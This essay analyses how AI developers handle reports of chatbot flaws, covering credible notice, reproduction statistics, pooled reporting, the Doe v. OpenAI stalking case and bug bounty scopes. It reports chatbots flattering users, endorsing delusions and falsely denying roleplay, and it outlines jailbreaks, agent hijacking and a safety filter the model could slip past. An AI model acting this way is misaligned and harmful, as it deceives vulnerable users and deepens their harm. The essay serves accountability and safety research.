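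Whether a character's behavior counts as a flaw depends largely on whether the user still knows that the character is fictional, and that can change during a conversation. A tester can step out of the story and sincerely ask whether the character is real. One chatbot quoted in the letter replied, "No, I'm not roleplaying". That reply is a flaw even in an app that sells fiction, because the user has stopped asking for fiction.

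Persuading someone of a true belief can also be a flaw, since manipulation depends on the method, not the conclusion. A chatbot that invents a death toll to frighten a parent into vaccinating a child has manipulated the parent, even if vaccination is the right choice. A report should identify the invented figure without debating the merits of vaccination. OpenAI's 2025 rules restrict more than manipulation. The model may argue a case when a user asks it to, and it may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but it should not otherwise "try to persuade the user". Yet when a user believes that newscasters can read their thoughts, the approved reply asks whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention what the user was thinking. That question is plainly meant to make the user doubt the belief. It respects the user's judgment because the user can check the answer, which seems a better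 test than whether the model was trying to persuade.

The last case is a harm that appears only after hundreds of messages. Each reply may be only slightly warmer or more certain than the one before, and look acceptable by itself. The Spec's examples are mostly one or two exchanges long, and OpenAI explains that they are not meant to simulate a full, realistic conversation. Cattell and colleagues propose a reporting template that pairs sample inputs with outputs, which also fits short exchanges best. The definition in *FLARE-AI* fits long conversations better, because a long conversation can be one of the "conditions" that allow a violation. The 2025 Spec also notes that ChatGPT may drop the oldest messages when a conversation grows too long, so the model may lose evidence such as the passage in which the user was still doubtful.

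A long conversation can still show a definite flaw. The Spec forbids "escalating" an ungrounded belief, and escalation takes time. A tester can put the same claim to the model at the start of a conversation and again after 300 messages. If the model disputes the claim the first time and endorses it the second, though the user has offered no new evidence, the conversation itself has changed the model's answer.

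## What makes a report credible

A tester who puts the same claim to a model at the start of a conversation and again after 300 messages can give the developer a result to check. Most people who complain about a chatbot have much less evidence. They may have a screenshot, remember what the chatbot wrote, or have noticed that a brother has stopped sleeping. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can't fully investigate every complaint, but it also can't reasonably wait for proof, because much of the evidence is in its own records.

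Credible notice is a report that a reasonable developer would investigate. It requires more than a bare complaint but less than proof, and the developer must look into it but need not agree with it. This is a practical standard, separate from the legal questions of what a company actually knew and what the law treats it as knowing. Whether a report meets this standard depends on how specific it is, what evidence comes with it, whether anyone can reproduce the behavior, how severe the harm would be and who sent it.

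### What a report should contain

"Your chatbot is making my brother ill" gives an engineer nowhere to start. Suppose the sender adds that the brother has used the app every night since March, that its memory feature is on, and that on May 4 the chatbot told him his neighbors were signaling to him. The engineer can now look for that conversation and find out which model produced it.

Developers who advised Longpre and colleagues on their reporting form wanted to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, which affects the laws that apply. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it on a website, through an API or inside other companies' products. Most of the 12 reporting systems Longpre and colleagues compared collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

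Longer forms help the recipient sort reports faster, but they also discourage people from reporting. The forms in the comparison ranged from 7 fields to 53. It would be fair to expect each side to supply what it can easily find out. The user knows what the chatbot wrote and what happened next, while the developer can usually work out the version from the account and the time. It would be unreasonable to reject a report for lacking a version number that the app never displayed.

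A full transcript is much better evidence than a screenshot, which leaves out the earlier messages. If a user who is writing a play asks a chatbot for a line calling them a prophet, a screenshot of the reply alone looks alarming.

The more severe a reported flaw is, the less evidence a developer should require before it investigates. A 5 percent chance that a chatbot is telling teenagers to stop their medication justifies a day of an engineer's time, while the same chance that it overpraises users' poems probably doesn't.

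### Who is reporting

The user usually has the transcript but may be the person least likely to complain. Someone whose chatbot has convinced them that they made a great discovery sees nothing to report. Relatives and former partners notice lost sleep and broken friendships, but they rarely have the transcript, and they may blame the chatbot for an illness that began before the person used it. Their reports tend to be good evidence of harm but weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. The developer can often find the missing evidence by reading the conversation.

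A researcher can run a model hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. But test conversations are often short, and a researcher who uses an API may miss features of the consumer app, such as memory. An employee may have seen internal test results or complaint counts that no outsider can get. That employee may also have signed a confidentiality agreement and may be easy to identify from the details in the report. Only 3 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared accept anonymous reports.

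Regulators can collect complaints from many people and demand records. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general announced a subpoena of OpenAI over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). But a regulator's letter may repeat what journalists have already found. The attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 cited a Reuters report about a retiree and a Meta chatbot, so their letter was not independent evidence about that case. Journalists can interview families and read transcripts, but they choose striking cases, so the number of stories is a poor guide to how often something happens.

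The company's monitoring can cover far more conversations than any outsider sees, but it mostly finds what its designers built it to detect. A filter for weapons content may miss a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a paranoid user.

Some bounty platforms rank reporters by their past success. McGregor and colleagues recommend this for AI flaws, because spot checks at DEF CON found several reports whose arguments didn't match their own data. Such rankings suit professional bug hunters, but a stalking victim or a worried parent may only ever send one report, and it would be ranked at the bottom. It seems better for developers to use a report's source to choose what to check first, such as whether a transcript is genuine, than to use it to decide whether to check the report at all.

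### Reproducing rare behavior

Suppose a model endorses a user's delusion in 1 percent of long conversations. An engineer who checks a report of this by running 20 long conversations has about an 18 percent chance of seeing the behavior, because the chance of 20 clean runs is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. Most of the time, the engineer would close a true report as impossible to reproduce.

To be confident that the rate is below 1 percent, the engineer needs many more clean runs. The usual standard is 95 percent confidence, which takes 299 runs, because a behavior with a 1 percent rate has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in that many. Dividing 3 by the rate gives the approximate number of runs needed, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

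Even a flaw that appears in 1 in 10,000 conversations would occur about 10,000 times a day in a product that handles 100 million conversations a day.

OpenAI's bounty program requires a behavior to recur in at least half of all attempts. That rule makes some sense for a jailbreak, since an attacker wants a method that works on demand, but it would exclude a behavior that appears in 1 percent of attempts. A fair test for rare behavior would use enough trials to distinguish the rate the reporter alleges from the highest rate the developer considers tolerable.

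For example, suppose a reporter alleges that a behavior occurs at a rate of 1 percent, and the developer's policy is to tolerate a rate of 0.1 percent. The developer runs 300 trials under the reported conditions and accepts the report if the behavior appears at least twice. If the true rate is 1 percent, the developer will accept the report about 80 percent of the time. If the true rate is only 0.1 percent, it will wrongly accept the report about 4 percent of the time. The developer should set the tolerable rate before running the trials, because afterward it will be tempted to choose a rate that excuses the results.

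Cattell and colleagues recognize that some behavior is unacceptable even once. If a chatbot has told a child how to hide from their parents that they stopped taking a prescribed medication, a genuine transcript should be enough to make the report credible, and the developer does not need to reproduce the behavior.

Even 300 clean trials of the same transcript don't measure how the model responds to the many other conversations that could go wrong in a similar way. If the developer simulates the user with another model, the simulated user may not behave like a person in crisis. The developer also needs to test the version the user had, since clean results from a newer one don't disprove the report.

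When a behavior occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, searching past conversations is more practical than running new ones. A random sample of 100,000 should contain about ten cases, but the company can find them only if its privacy rules allow the search and it has a way to recognize the behavior. Recognition is hard when cases are so rare. In 100 million conversations, a filter that correctly classifies 99 percent of both real cases and harmless conversations would catch 9,900 of the 10,000 real cases, but it would also flag about a million harmless conversations. Only about one flag in a hundred would be right, so an automated flag is weak evidence until a person has read the conversation.

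### What the DEF CON panel found hard to judge

At the 2024 DEF CON trial of the OLMo model, the organizers put unachievable claims in the model's documentation to give people something to disprove. The review panel did the easy checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed them. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review.

Software recorded every prompt and reply, so participants could not mislead the panel by submitting ten failures and leaving out a thousand successes. An ordinary report comes with no such record, although a developer that hosts its own model may be able to reconstruct one from the reporter's account history.

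Counting failures was difficult because someone has to label each reply as harmful or harmless to show a pattern, and the software gave participants no way to do this. They described their judgments in free text, and the available automated scoring caused more confusion than it resolved. McGregor and colleagues consider a labeling tool the most valuable addition a future event could make. Agreeing on labels would probably be even harder for flattery, since readers may disagree about where encouragement becomes flattery.

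The participants also could not see how the product worked. OLMo ran with a separate filter called WildGuard, which was supposed to stop harmful exchanges. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the organizers had connected the two more loosely than intended. When WildGuard detected a problem, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse instead of blocking the reply, and OLMo could still comply. Many reports directly or indirectly reflected this arrangement. The people who filed them had found real failures without knowing the cause, so a developer shouldn't require outsiders to identify the cause before investigating.

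Some reports required specialist knowledge. Panelists had to work out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance, and they consulted legal experts on other submissions. They suspect they were able to handle all 200 reports partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds, and they expect more varied reports from a wider public. They advise developers that can't judge reports about some use of a model to consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. This works for chemistry, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can hardly prohibit conversations with people who are lonely or unwell.

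Most submissions tried to get harmful material past the filter, so the trial provides little direct evidence about reports of sycophancy or delusion. Few participants knew at first how to document a pattern, and several learned by talking to the panel, which effectively served as a help desk. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the event would have succeeded without those conversations. The most transferable lesson may be that a developer who receives a worrying report with little detail can ask for what is missing before rejecting it.

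### Adding up weak reports

A report too thin to investigate by itself may matter when fifty others resemble it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which people affected by an AI product report bad experiences, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns in them trigger action.

One possible model for handling reports of AI flaws is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), through which US health agencies collect reports of illness after vaccination. A single report can't show that a vaccine caused an illness, since people also fall ill by coincidence. Instead, the agencies look for illnesses that appear unusually often in reports about a particular vaccine.

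The proportional reporting ratio is a standard calculation for this in drug safety. Applied to chatbots, it would compare the share of one model's reports that concern a given problem, such as delusions, with the same share for all other models. The invented figures below show how it works.

| | Reports of delusion | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under study | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
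| All other models | c = 40 | d = 7,960 | 8,000 |

The ratio is [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]. Here delusions make up 30 of 1,000 reports (3 percent) for the model under study and 40 of 8,000 (0.5 percent) for the others, so the ratio is 6. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that the model causes six times as many delusions, because the calculation doesn't account for the number of users or conversations.

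Publicity can distort the ratio. If a newspaper story about the model prompts 60 more people to report old cases of delusion, the ratio rises from 6 to about 17, though the model has not changed. Unrelated complaints can hide a problem. If an outage brings in 2,000 complaints about lost chats, reports of delusion fall to 1 percent of the model's total and the ratio drops to 2. Duplicate reports inflate the count. With only two or three cases, the ratio can also vary widely by chance.

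A developer can correct for some of this because it knows how many conversations each model handled and can calculate the number of reports per million conversations. It can also compare a new version with the previous one, whose users are likely to be similar. It must also allow for the number of comparisons it makes. If it checks 20 kinds of behavior every week and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each, it should expect about one false alarm a week. Dai and colleagues point to sequential tests, statistical methods that limit false alarms while reports keep arriving.

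Reports are also more useful if they include details about the people affected. Doctors who noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination at first discussed it as a general problem. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the added risk appeared to be limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by group could have revealed this sooner. Similarly, a chatbot might be safe for most people but dangerous for those who talk to it all night.

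An organization that answers complaints one by one can miss such patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found troubling trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from analyzing them together. An AI company could likewise send every reporter a polite and accurate reply without noticing that they had all described the same flaw.

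Users did some of this pooling on social media in April 2025, when they posted examples of GPT-4o's flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The examples spread because they were funny or shocking and easy to produce. Reddit threads from around the same time described severe "spiritual delusions" that had developed over weeks, but Dai and colleagues saw no response as decisive. They acknowledge that delusions are harder to fix than a bad update, but suspect the response was also weaker because Reddit threads and magazine features present individual stories, which are less persuasive evidence of a pattern.

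Pooled reports are flawed data in some respects. People may flood a system with hostile reports, as they do with online reviews, and many who are harmed will never report anything. A company that runs its own system can ignore or hide the results, while an outside group may lack the money to keep one running. These are good reasons to treat a high ratio as credible notice, which calls for an investigation, not as a finding against the developer.

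### *Doe v. OpenAI*

A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on April 9, 2026 concerns several warnings about one ChatGPT user. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, is the user's former girlfriend. The account that follows consists of allegations from the *Complaint* (2026) by her lawyers, Edelson PC.

After months of heavy use of GPT-4o, the man came to believe he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. The chatbot praised his work and told him powerful forces were watching him. When Doe urged him to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity". He also used it to write dozens of reports, styled as clinical assessments, that presented Doe as abusive and psychologically disturbed, and he sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

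On August 28, 2025, OpenAI deactivated a user's account for activity its automated system had classified under "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company upheld the decision the same day after what it described as a careful review. The next day it restored the account, told him the deactivation had been incorrect and apologized.

Over the following days, he emailed OpenAI's Trust and Safety team about his paid subscription, which was still missing. He linked to one of the reports about Doe, which gave her full name. The team told him to check that he had logged in to the right account. He replied that it was a matter of life or death and that he was writing 215 scientific papers, so fast that he couldn't read them.

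Doe wrote to OpenAI on November 13. She named the man, gave his email address, called him her stalker, and described the reports and the people who had received them. She asked for a permanent ban and offered more documents. OpenAI replied the next day, calling her report "extremely serious and troubling" and saying it was reviewing the information. She heard nothing more. The man went on to threaten her, and in January 2026 police arrested him on charges that included communicating bomb threats. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, but in April ordered his release because the state had taken too long to transfer him to a mental health facility.

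OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was reviewing the lawsuit and had suspended the relevant accounts. It added that it had kept improving ChatGPT's training to recognize distress, calm conversations and guide people toward real-world support. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), the company says it suspended the account on April 8, when it was first informed of the situation. That claim is hard to reconcile with the November reply Doe describes, unless "the situation" meant the man's release, which the court ordered on April 8.

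OpenAI's lawyers agreed to suspend the account "pending a full review" but did not commit to warning other possible victims or handing over the chat logs, according to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). On April 13 a judge ordered the company to keep the account suspended until a hearing on May 6 and to give the logs to Doe's lawyers by April 17. The emergency order did not settle whether the allegations are true.

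If the complaint describes Doe's email accurately, the email was credible notice. It identified the account, explained the harm and came from the person being harmed. A former partner could invent such a story to get someone banned, but OpenAI could have checked it against the account. Doe had no access to the chat logs, so she had to rely on what the man sent her and can't know whether anyone at OpenAI opened the account after her email. She knows only that she saw no result.

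The earlier signals are harder to interpret. Her lawyers emphasize two conversation titles in a screenshot the man sent her, "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) suggests that the second probably refers to his theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates the fetus. The complaint supports this innocent reading, since the man's list of papers includes one on that subject. The August reversal might also have an innocent explanation. A reviewer who looked for weapons and found only theories about breathing could have honestly called the flag a mistake, without asking whether the man was unwell or fixated on someone.

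By November, though, OpenAI had the flag, the man's own emails and Doe's report, all about the same account. Each made the others more credible, but only if someone read them together. The reply to Doe came from the general support address, not the Trust and Safety team, which had corresponded with the man in August.

### Notice about a user and notice about the model

Doe's email warned that a particular man was using ChatGPT to stalk her, and that ChatGPT's quick, authoritative-sounding documents were validating his delusions and making him more extreme. The first warning would lose its urgency if he never used the product again, but the second would still matter because the model could affect other users in the same way.

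Her legal claims divide in a similar way. The claim of negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it, depends on what OpenAI knew about the man, and the claims of defective design and failure to warn depend on what it knew about GPT-4o. Her emergency application sought to cut off one user's access, while the lawsuit, as Bloomberg Government reports, asks for safeguards against reinforcing delusional beliefs and a ban on generating diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people.

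The evidence a developer needs depends on the warning. One well-supported report can justify suspending an account, and the developer may have only hours to decide because someone may be in danger. It should also consider that the user may be innocent. OpenAI's lawyers told the court that barring a person from using ChatGPT for any purpose might violate his right to free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy shares that concern about a court order but sees no free speech obstacle to OpenAI choosing to suspend the account.

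One stalking victim's report can't show how often a model feeds delusions, but Doe's email added a detailed case to a pattern OpenAI already knew about. The company had withdrawn the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. In August, as her lawyers point out, it acknowledged that GPT-4o had fallen short in recognizing signs of delusion and that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

The distinction also limits what a company can prove by denying that it knew about a user. In a suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even if both points are correct, a company can have notice that its model encourages violent users without knowing what a particular user plans.

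A developer that receives an email like Doe's should therefore open two cases. The account team would quickly decide whether to suspend the user, while the people responsible for the model would record the behavior, look for similar reports and test whether the model still does it. The second case should not close just because the first has. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, officially because fewer people were using it. The model named in the lawsuit was thus no longer available there when the company suspended the man's account, but the company still needed to know whether its successors behaved the same way.

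## What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty's scope shows which reports a company wants enough to pay for. The large AI developers pay outsiders who find ways to steal data or take over accounts, and some pay for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI do not advertise rewards for showing that a chatbot flatters its users or deepens their delusions, though one clause in an OpenAI program could cover such a report.

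### From security flaws to jailbreaks

OpenAI (2023) announced its first bug bounty on April 11, 2023, which paid $200 to $20,000 for security flaws but did not cover the model's behavior. Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts the program, explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need "substantial research and a broader approach" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). According to TechTarget, the program's page directed people to report these issues through a separate form, so that OpenAI's researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

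Anthropic already had an invitation-only program that paid for reports of safety issues in its released models, so Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) slightly overstated the case when it reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many topics. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* later described a top reward of $25,000 and a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

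OpenAI followed with a similar offer, the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), which promised $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten set questions on biology and chemistry. In July 2026, OpenAI turned the contest into a standing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

Most other programs still resemble OpenAI's 2023 rules. Anthropic's policy, dated May 2026, limits its public bounty to infrastructure and code. Google pays most for attacks that change a victim's account or data (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*), and bonuses for quality and novelty can raise the reward by half (TechRadar, *Google launches AI bug bounties*). Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* and xAI's rules both require a security impact. Meta wants reports of privacy or security issues in its language models, such as a way to extract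 training data.

A researcher found that changing an identification number in Meta AI revealed other people's prompts and the replies to them. Meta fixed the flaw within about a month and paid $10,000, according to TechRadar's *Bug that would expose user AI prompts and responses patched*.

Rewards for security flaws have also grown. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported OpenAI's new maximum of $172,000, including bonuses, in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Schock (2026), in *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*, lists rewards of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, before bonuses. Typical payments are far smaller. OpenAI's security bounty paid an average of $590.95 in early 2026, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*.

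The programs also differ on secrecy. According to Programmer DD's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, OpenAI's 2023 rules required researchers to keep their findings secret until the company authorized publication, typically within 90 days. Meta's *Terms & conditions* require only "reasonable time" to investigate and mitigate the issue. The table compares these programs with OpenAI's newer Safety Bug Bounty, using the reward limit reported in SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

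| Program | Pays for | Excludes | Top reward | Proof | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security flaws in its products | Model safety issues | $100,000; about $172,000 with bonuses | A verified vulnerability | Until OpenAI authorizes release (2023 rule) |
| OpenAI, safety | Harmful or hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses without demonstrable impact | $7,500 at launch | Consistent reproduction and suggested mitigations | Same rules as the security program |
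| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks; sometimes smaller awards for partial success | Findings unrelated to its biosafety test | $50,000 | Success on a preset biosafety test | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, public | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Model content and responses | Policy states no maximum | Reproducible steps and a working proof of concept | Until Anthropic confirms in writing |
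| Google, AI | Attacks on accounts, data and model parameters | Jailbreaks, alignment issues and other content issues | $20,000; $30,000 with bonuses | A clear security or abuse issue | Allows public disclosure |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Security flaws of at least moderate severity | Content issues; leaked system prompts | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | Reproduction on the latest version | Coordinated disclosure |
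| Meta | Privacy and security flaws | Bugs with no privacy or security risk | Discretionary; $500 minimum | A security bug, tested on permitted accounts | Reasonable time before publication |
| xAI | Security flaws | Flaws that affect only the tester | $20,000 | A verifiable flaw with security impact; video alone is not enough | Its security file states none |

The entry on Google's confidentiality terms comes from the survey by Longpre and colleagues. OpenAI's biology bounty is the most restrictive, with a 2025 confidentiality agreement that covered every prompt, reply, finding and communication. Such broad confidentiality is easier to defend for a method that could help make a weapon than for evidence that a model flatters users.

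### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second public program, for risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It covers three areas. The first is agents, which are models that can act for the user, for instance by browsing the web or sending email. The second is leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including how its models reason. The third is ways to get around its account controls, such as evading a ban. The last two protect the company at least as much as its users.

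In the first area, OpenAI will pay for a demonstration that an outsider's text can hijack a user's agent and make it leak private information or do something harmful. The hijacking must work at least 50 percent of the time, a threshold OpenAI sets only for this kind of attack.

The reliability of a threshold of this kind depends on the number of attempts. If an attack works 60 percent of the time, a tester who tries it ten times has about an 83 percent chance of seeing at least five successes, so roughly one sound report in six would miss the threshold. An attack that works only 40 percent of the time would pass about 37 percent of the time. With 100 attempts, the first attack would pass about 98 percent of the time and the second about 3 percent.

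The 50 percent rule makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. If an attack works on one agent in ten and 10,000 agents encounter it, the attacker hijacks about 1,000 of them.

OpenAI will also consider other harmful actions by an agent if the report shows "plausible and material harm". This wording does not require an attacker. If an agent misread a request and emailed a user's medical records to a colleague, a researcher could report that under this heading. In the stalking case Jane Doe described, the man sent the reports about her himself. If an agent had sent them for him, the program might have covered that action, though apparently not the conversations that led to it.

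Conversations have to qualify under a separate clause, which says OpenAI may consider, case by case, flaws that create "direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". In 2023, OpenAI cited the lack of a discrete fix to explain why it excluded model safety altogether. A flaw must now have such a fix to qualify for payment.

Suppose ChatGPT gives users in one country an outdated number for a crisis line. The path to harm is direct, and OpenAI can replace the number. A tendency to agree with paranoid users may harm many more people, but to be paid for reporting it, someone would have to propose a discrete remedy without seeing the training data, the system prompt or the company's own tests. Whether such a remedy exists matters for repairing the flaw, but requiring one for payment favors flaws that are easy to fix over flaws that do the most damage.

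According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's bug bounty program gives its top reward to reports that describe severe, consistently reproducible issues and make clear recommendations, and OpenAI decides whether to pay and how much. Quinn found on Bugcrowd that the program rewarded two reports in its first few days, with an average payment of $500.

### One report, sent to every program

Suppose a user is unsure whether the neighbors are sending coded signals, and after 300 messages with a chatbot is certain that they are. With the user's permission, a researcher submits the transcript and shows that the model disputes the claim in a new conversation but endorses it at the end of this one. Nobody has attacked the system. Assume the same thing has happened on each company's chatbot.

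OpenAI would reject the report under its security and biology bounties but might accept it under the Safety Bug Bounty's case-by-case clause. The researcher could argue that the path to harm is direct and suggest, for example, that the product periodically check the user's claim in a new conversation without the earlier agreement. OpenAI could reasonably reply that this is a research project rather than a discrete step.

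The researcher would also need to show that the behavior is reproducible, which depends on what counts as an attempt. One method is to give the model the first 299 messages again and generate only the last reply. The model might endorse the delusion in 90 percent of those runs, because the earlier messages already lead toward it. The other method is to start a new conversation each time with a simulated user, and perhaps 1 percent of those would end with the model endorsing the delusion. The first result shows that the model rarely recovers once a conversation has gone wrong, and the second estimates how often conversations go wrong. Both would be useful to a developer, but only the first looks "consistently reproducible".

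Regenerating the last reply is also much cheaper than rerunning the whole conversation. Assume that each message is 200 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and that the model costs $2 per million tokens it reads. Regenerating the last reply 300 times costs about $36. One full conversation costs about $9, because the model rereads the growing history before each of its 150 replies, for a total of 4.5 million tokens. Running 300 full conversations costs about $2,700, more than a $500 reward would cover. This estimate leaves out any discount for repeated text, the cost of the simulated user, and the time spent reading.

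Anthropic would not pay the researcher under its public program. It would direct them to an email address for model safety issues and ask for enough detail to replicate the problem. xAI also has an email address for safety issues. Google would not pay either, and would refer the researcher to the product's feedback function. These unpaid routes matter more to most users than bounties, but in their bounty rules the companies promise little about what happens to reports sent through them.

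Microsoft excludes content issues from its Copilot bounty but accepts reports of them through the same researcher portal, under the label "AI derived harm". Its separate classification of AI flaws includes content that encourages "behaviors that may lead to physical or psychological injury", which could cover the delusion. Another category, for false or misleading content, fits less well because it requires an intent to deceive or manipulate the public. Microsoft might therefore investigate the report, but it would not assign the severity rating that bounty payments depend on. If the flaw were in an OpenAI model, Microsoft would want the researcher to report it to OpenAI.

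Meta would probably close the report as invalid, because its bounty rules define a reportable bug as one that creates a security or privacy risk. The researcher may also lose some legal protection. Meta authorizes people to test the security of products in scope, and Anthropic promises not to sue people for researching vulnerabilities, but neither policy clearly covers someone who spends weeks pretending to be delusional.

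### Why the companies exclude behavior

Piao and colleagues collected the reasons AI vendors publish for refusing certain reports. Eight vendors cited too little demonstrable impact, seven said the behavior was expected, five said it was not reproducible, four said the risk was low, and two said they could not patch it.

OpenAI's 2023 argument belongs to the last group, and it has become harder to defend. The company now pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, which isn't a faulty line of code either. Google went further, warning in a policy quoted by Piao and colleagues that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI can still run a jailbreak bounty because it has written the test in advance, but it has no comparable public test for a conversation that feeds a delusion. The lack of an agreed test seems to explain the exclusion better than the difficulty of repair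 does.

Another reason is that security teams assume the person typing is the attacker. Google (2023) excluded misleading or false content that appears only in a person's own session, and xAI excludes "self-exploitation". These rules make sense when an attacker can harm nobody else. In a validation spiral, however, the person typing is the victim, and the rules treat them as an attacker who harmed only themselves.

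The volume of reports is a more serious problem. Garland (2026) reports in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* that technology companies complain that floods of poorly researched, AI-generated bug reports make real vulnerabilities harder to find. Google froze its bounty program for open-source software. Anthropic may close AI-written or theoretical reports as "Not Applicable" and asks every reporter for a working proof of concept. A bounty for examples of a model flattering users could attract even more reports, since anyone with a chatbot can produce one in a minute.

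But the volume of reports has not stopped companies from paying for findings they value. Schock notes that OpenAI quadrupled its security rewards in November 2026, the month after Garland described the flood of reports. A company could also make behavior reports require more work to file by asking for repeated trials and a comparison between neutral and leading prompts.

The companies also disagree about whether anyone can judge such reports consistently. The policies that Piao and colleagues studied put harmful or insecure output in scope ten times and out of scope twelve times. They put hallucination, in which a model makes something up, in scope once and out of scope six times. The nearly even split on harmful output suggests that some vendors find such reports manageable, although the category mixes offensive replies with technical problems. Delusion and flattery would be harder to judge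 than most of that category, because the same words can be kind to one user and dangerous to another.

A paid reporter also has a reason to steer the conversation. In the DEF CON trial, participants quickly turned to mass-producing easy jailbreaks that earned $50 each. Someone seeking a reward for a delusion report could play an increasingly insistent user in several conversations and submit only the one in which the model gave way.

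Existing rules against duplicate reports may be too strict for behavioral flaws. Anthropic pays one bounty for multiple vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, and under its 2023 rules Google did not pay for any issue it already knew about. Microsoft normally pays nothing for categories in which it is already investigating broad mitigations. Every developer knows that its models can be sycophantic, so under such rules a report that sycophancy is ten times worse for users who have not slept could count as a duplicate. A workable bounty for behavior would have to pay for new information about how often a known flaw occurs and whom it affects.

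The remaining difficulty is deciding how much to pay. A company that prices reports by the value of stolen data has no obvious way to price a report that its model gave a user a false belief. A reward that is too low attracts hasty work, while a high one may draw people away from security. When OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty opened, its top reward was $7,500, compared with $100,000 for security reports. Careful testing of long conversations might cost more than the program usually pays, so skilled researchers would have reason to look for something else.

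Piao and colleagues are cautious about bounties. They found that discrimination, toxicity and misinformation accounted for 41 percent of publicly reported AI incidents, but only 5 percent of vendors put such problems in scope. The 41 percent figure is probably inflated because the incident database relies heavily on news reports. Despite the gap, they recommend that vendors track these issues through dedicated reporting systems, rather than calling for them to be in scope.

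### Bounties for harm without an attacker

The best-known precedent is a contest that Twitter held in 2021 through AI Village at DEF CON. Twitter released the code for the algorithm that chose which part of a photograph to show in a preview, asked outsiders to demonstrate the harm it could do, and offered a top prize of $3,500. Judges used a published rubric to score entries on the kind of harm, its severity and how many people it might affect.

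Bogdan Kulynych won by generating artificial faces and altering them a little at a time. The algorithm tended to favor faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. The harm could occur without an attacker, and Kulynych had not found a coding error. A panel could still assess his work because it showed a consistent pattern and anyone with the released code could check it.

Twitter's task was easier than judging a chatbot. The cropping algorithm gave each part of an image a numerical score, so entrants could change one feature and measure the result. Twitter had also already found bias in the algorithm and begun to move away from automatic cropping, which made an embarrassing result less damaging. The contest shows that people can judge algorithmic harm under a rubric, but it provides little evidence about how a permanent program would handle thousands of entries.

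More recent examples are limited. Piao and colleagues found that the travel company Skyscanner invited bug hunters to test its AI for bias and supplied sample queries. Other vendors in their sample introduced prices for issues such as bias in 2024. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies that run bounties, treats safety as a category alongside security. Mozilla's 0DIN program pays for flaws found in other companies' models. Its *Program Scope* lists rewards from $500 to $15,000, but it targets security boundaries. None of these is an open offer to pay for evidence of sycophancy or delusion in a general chatbot.

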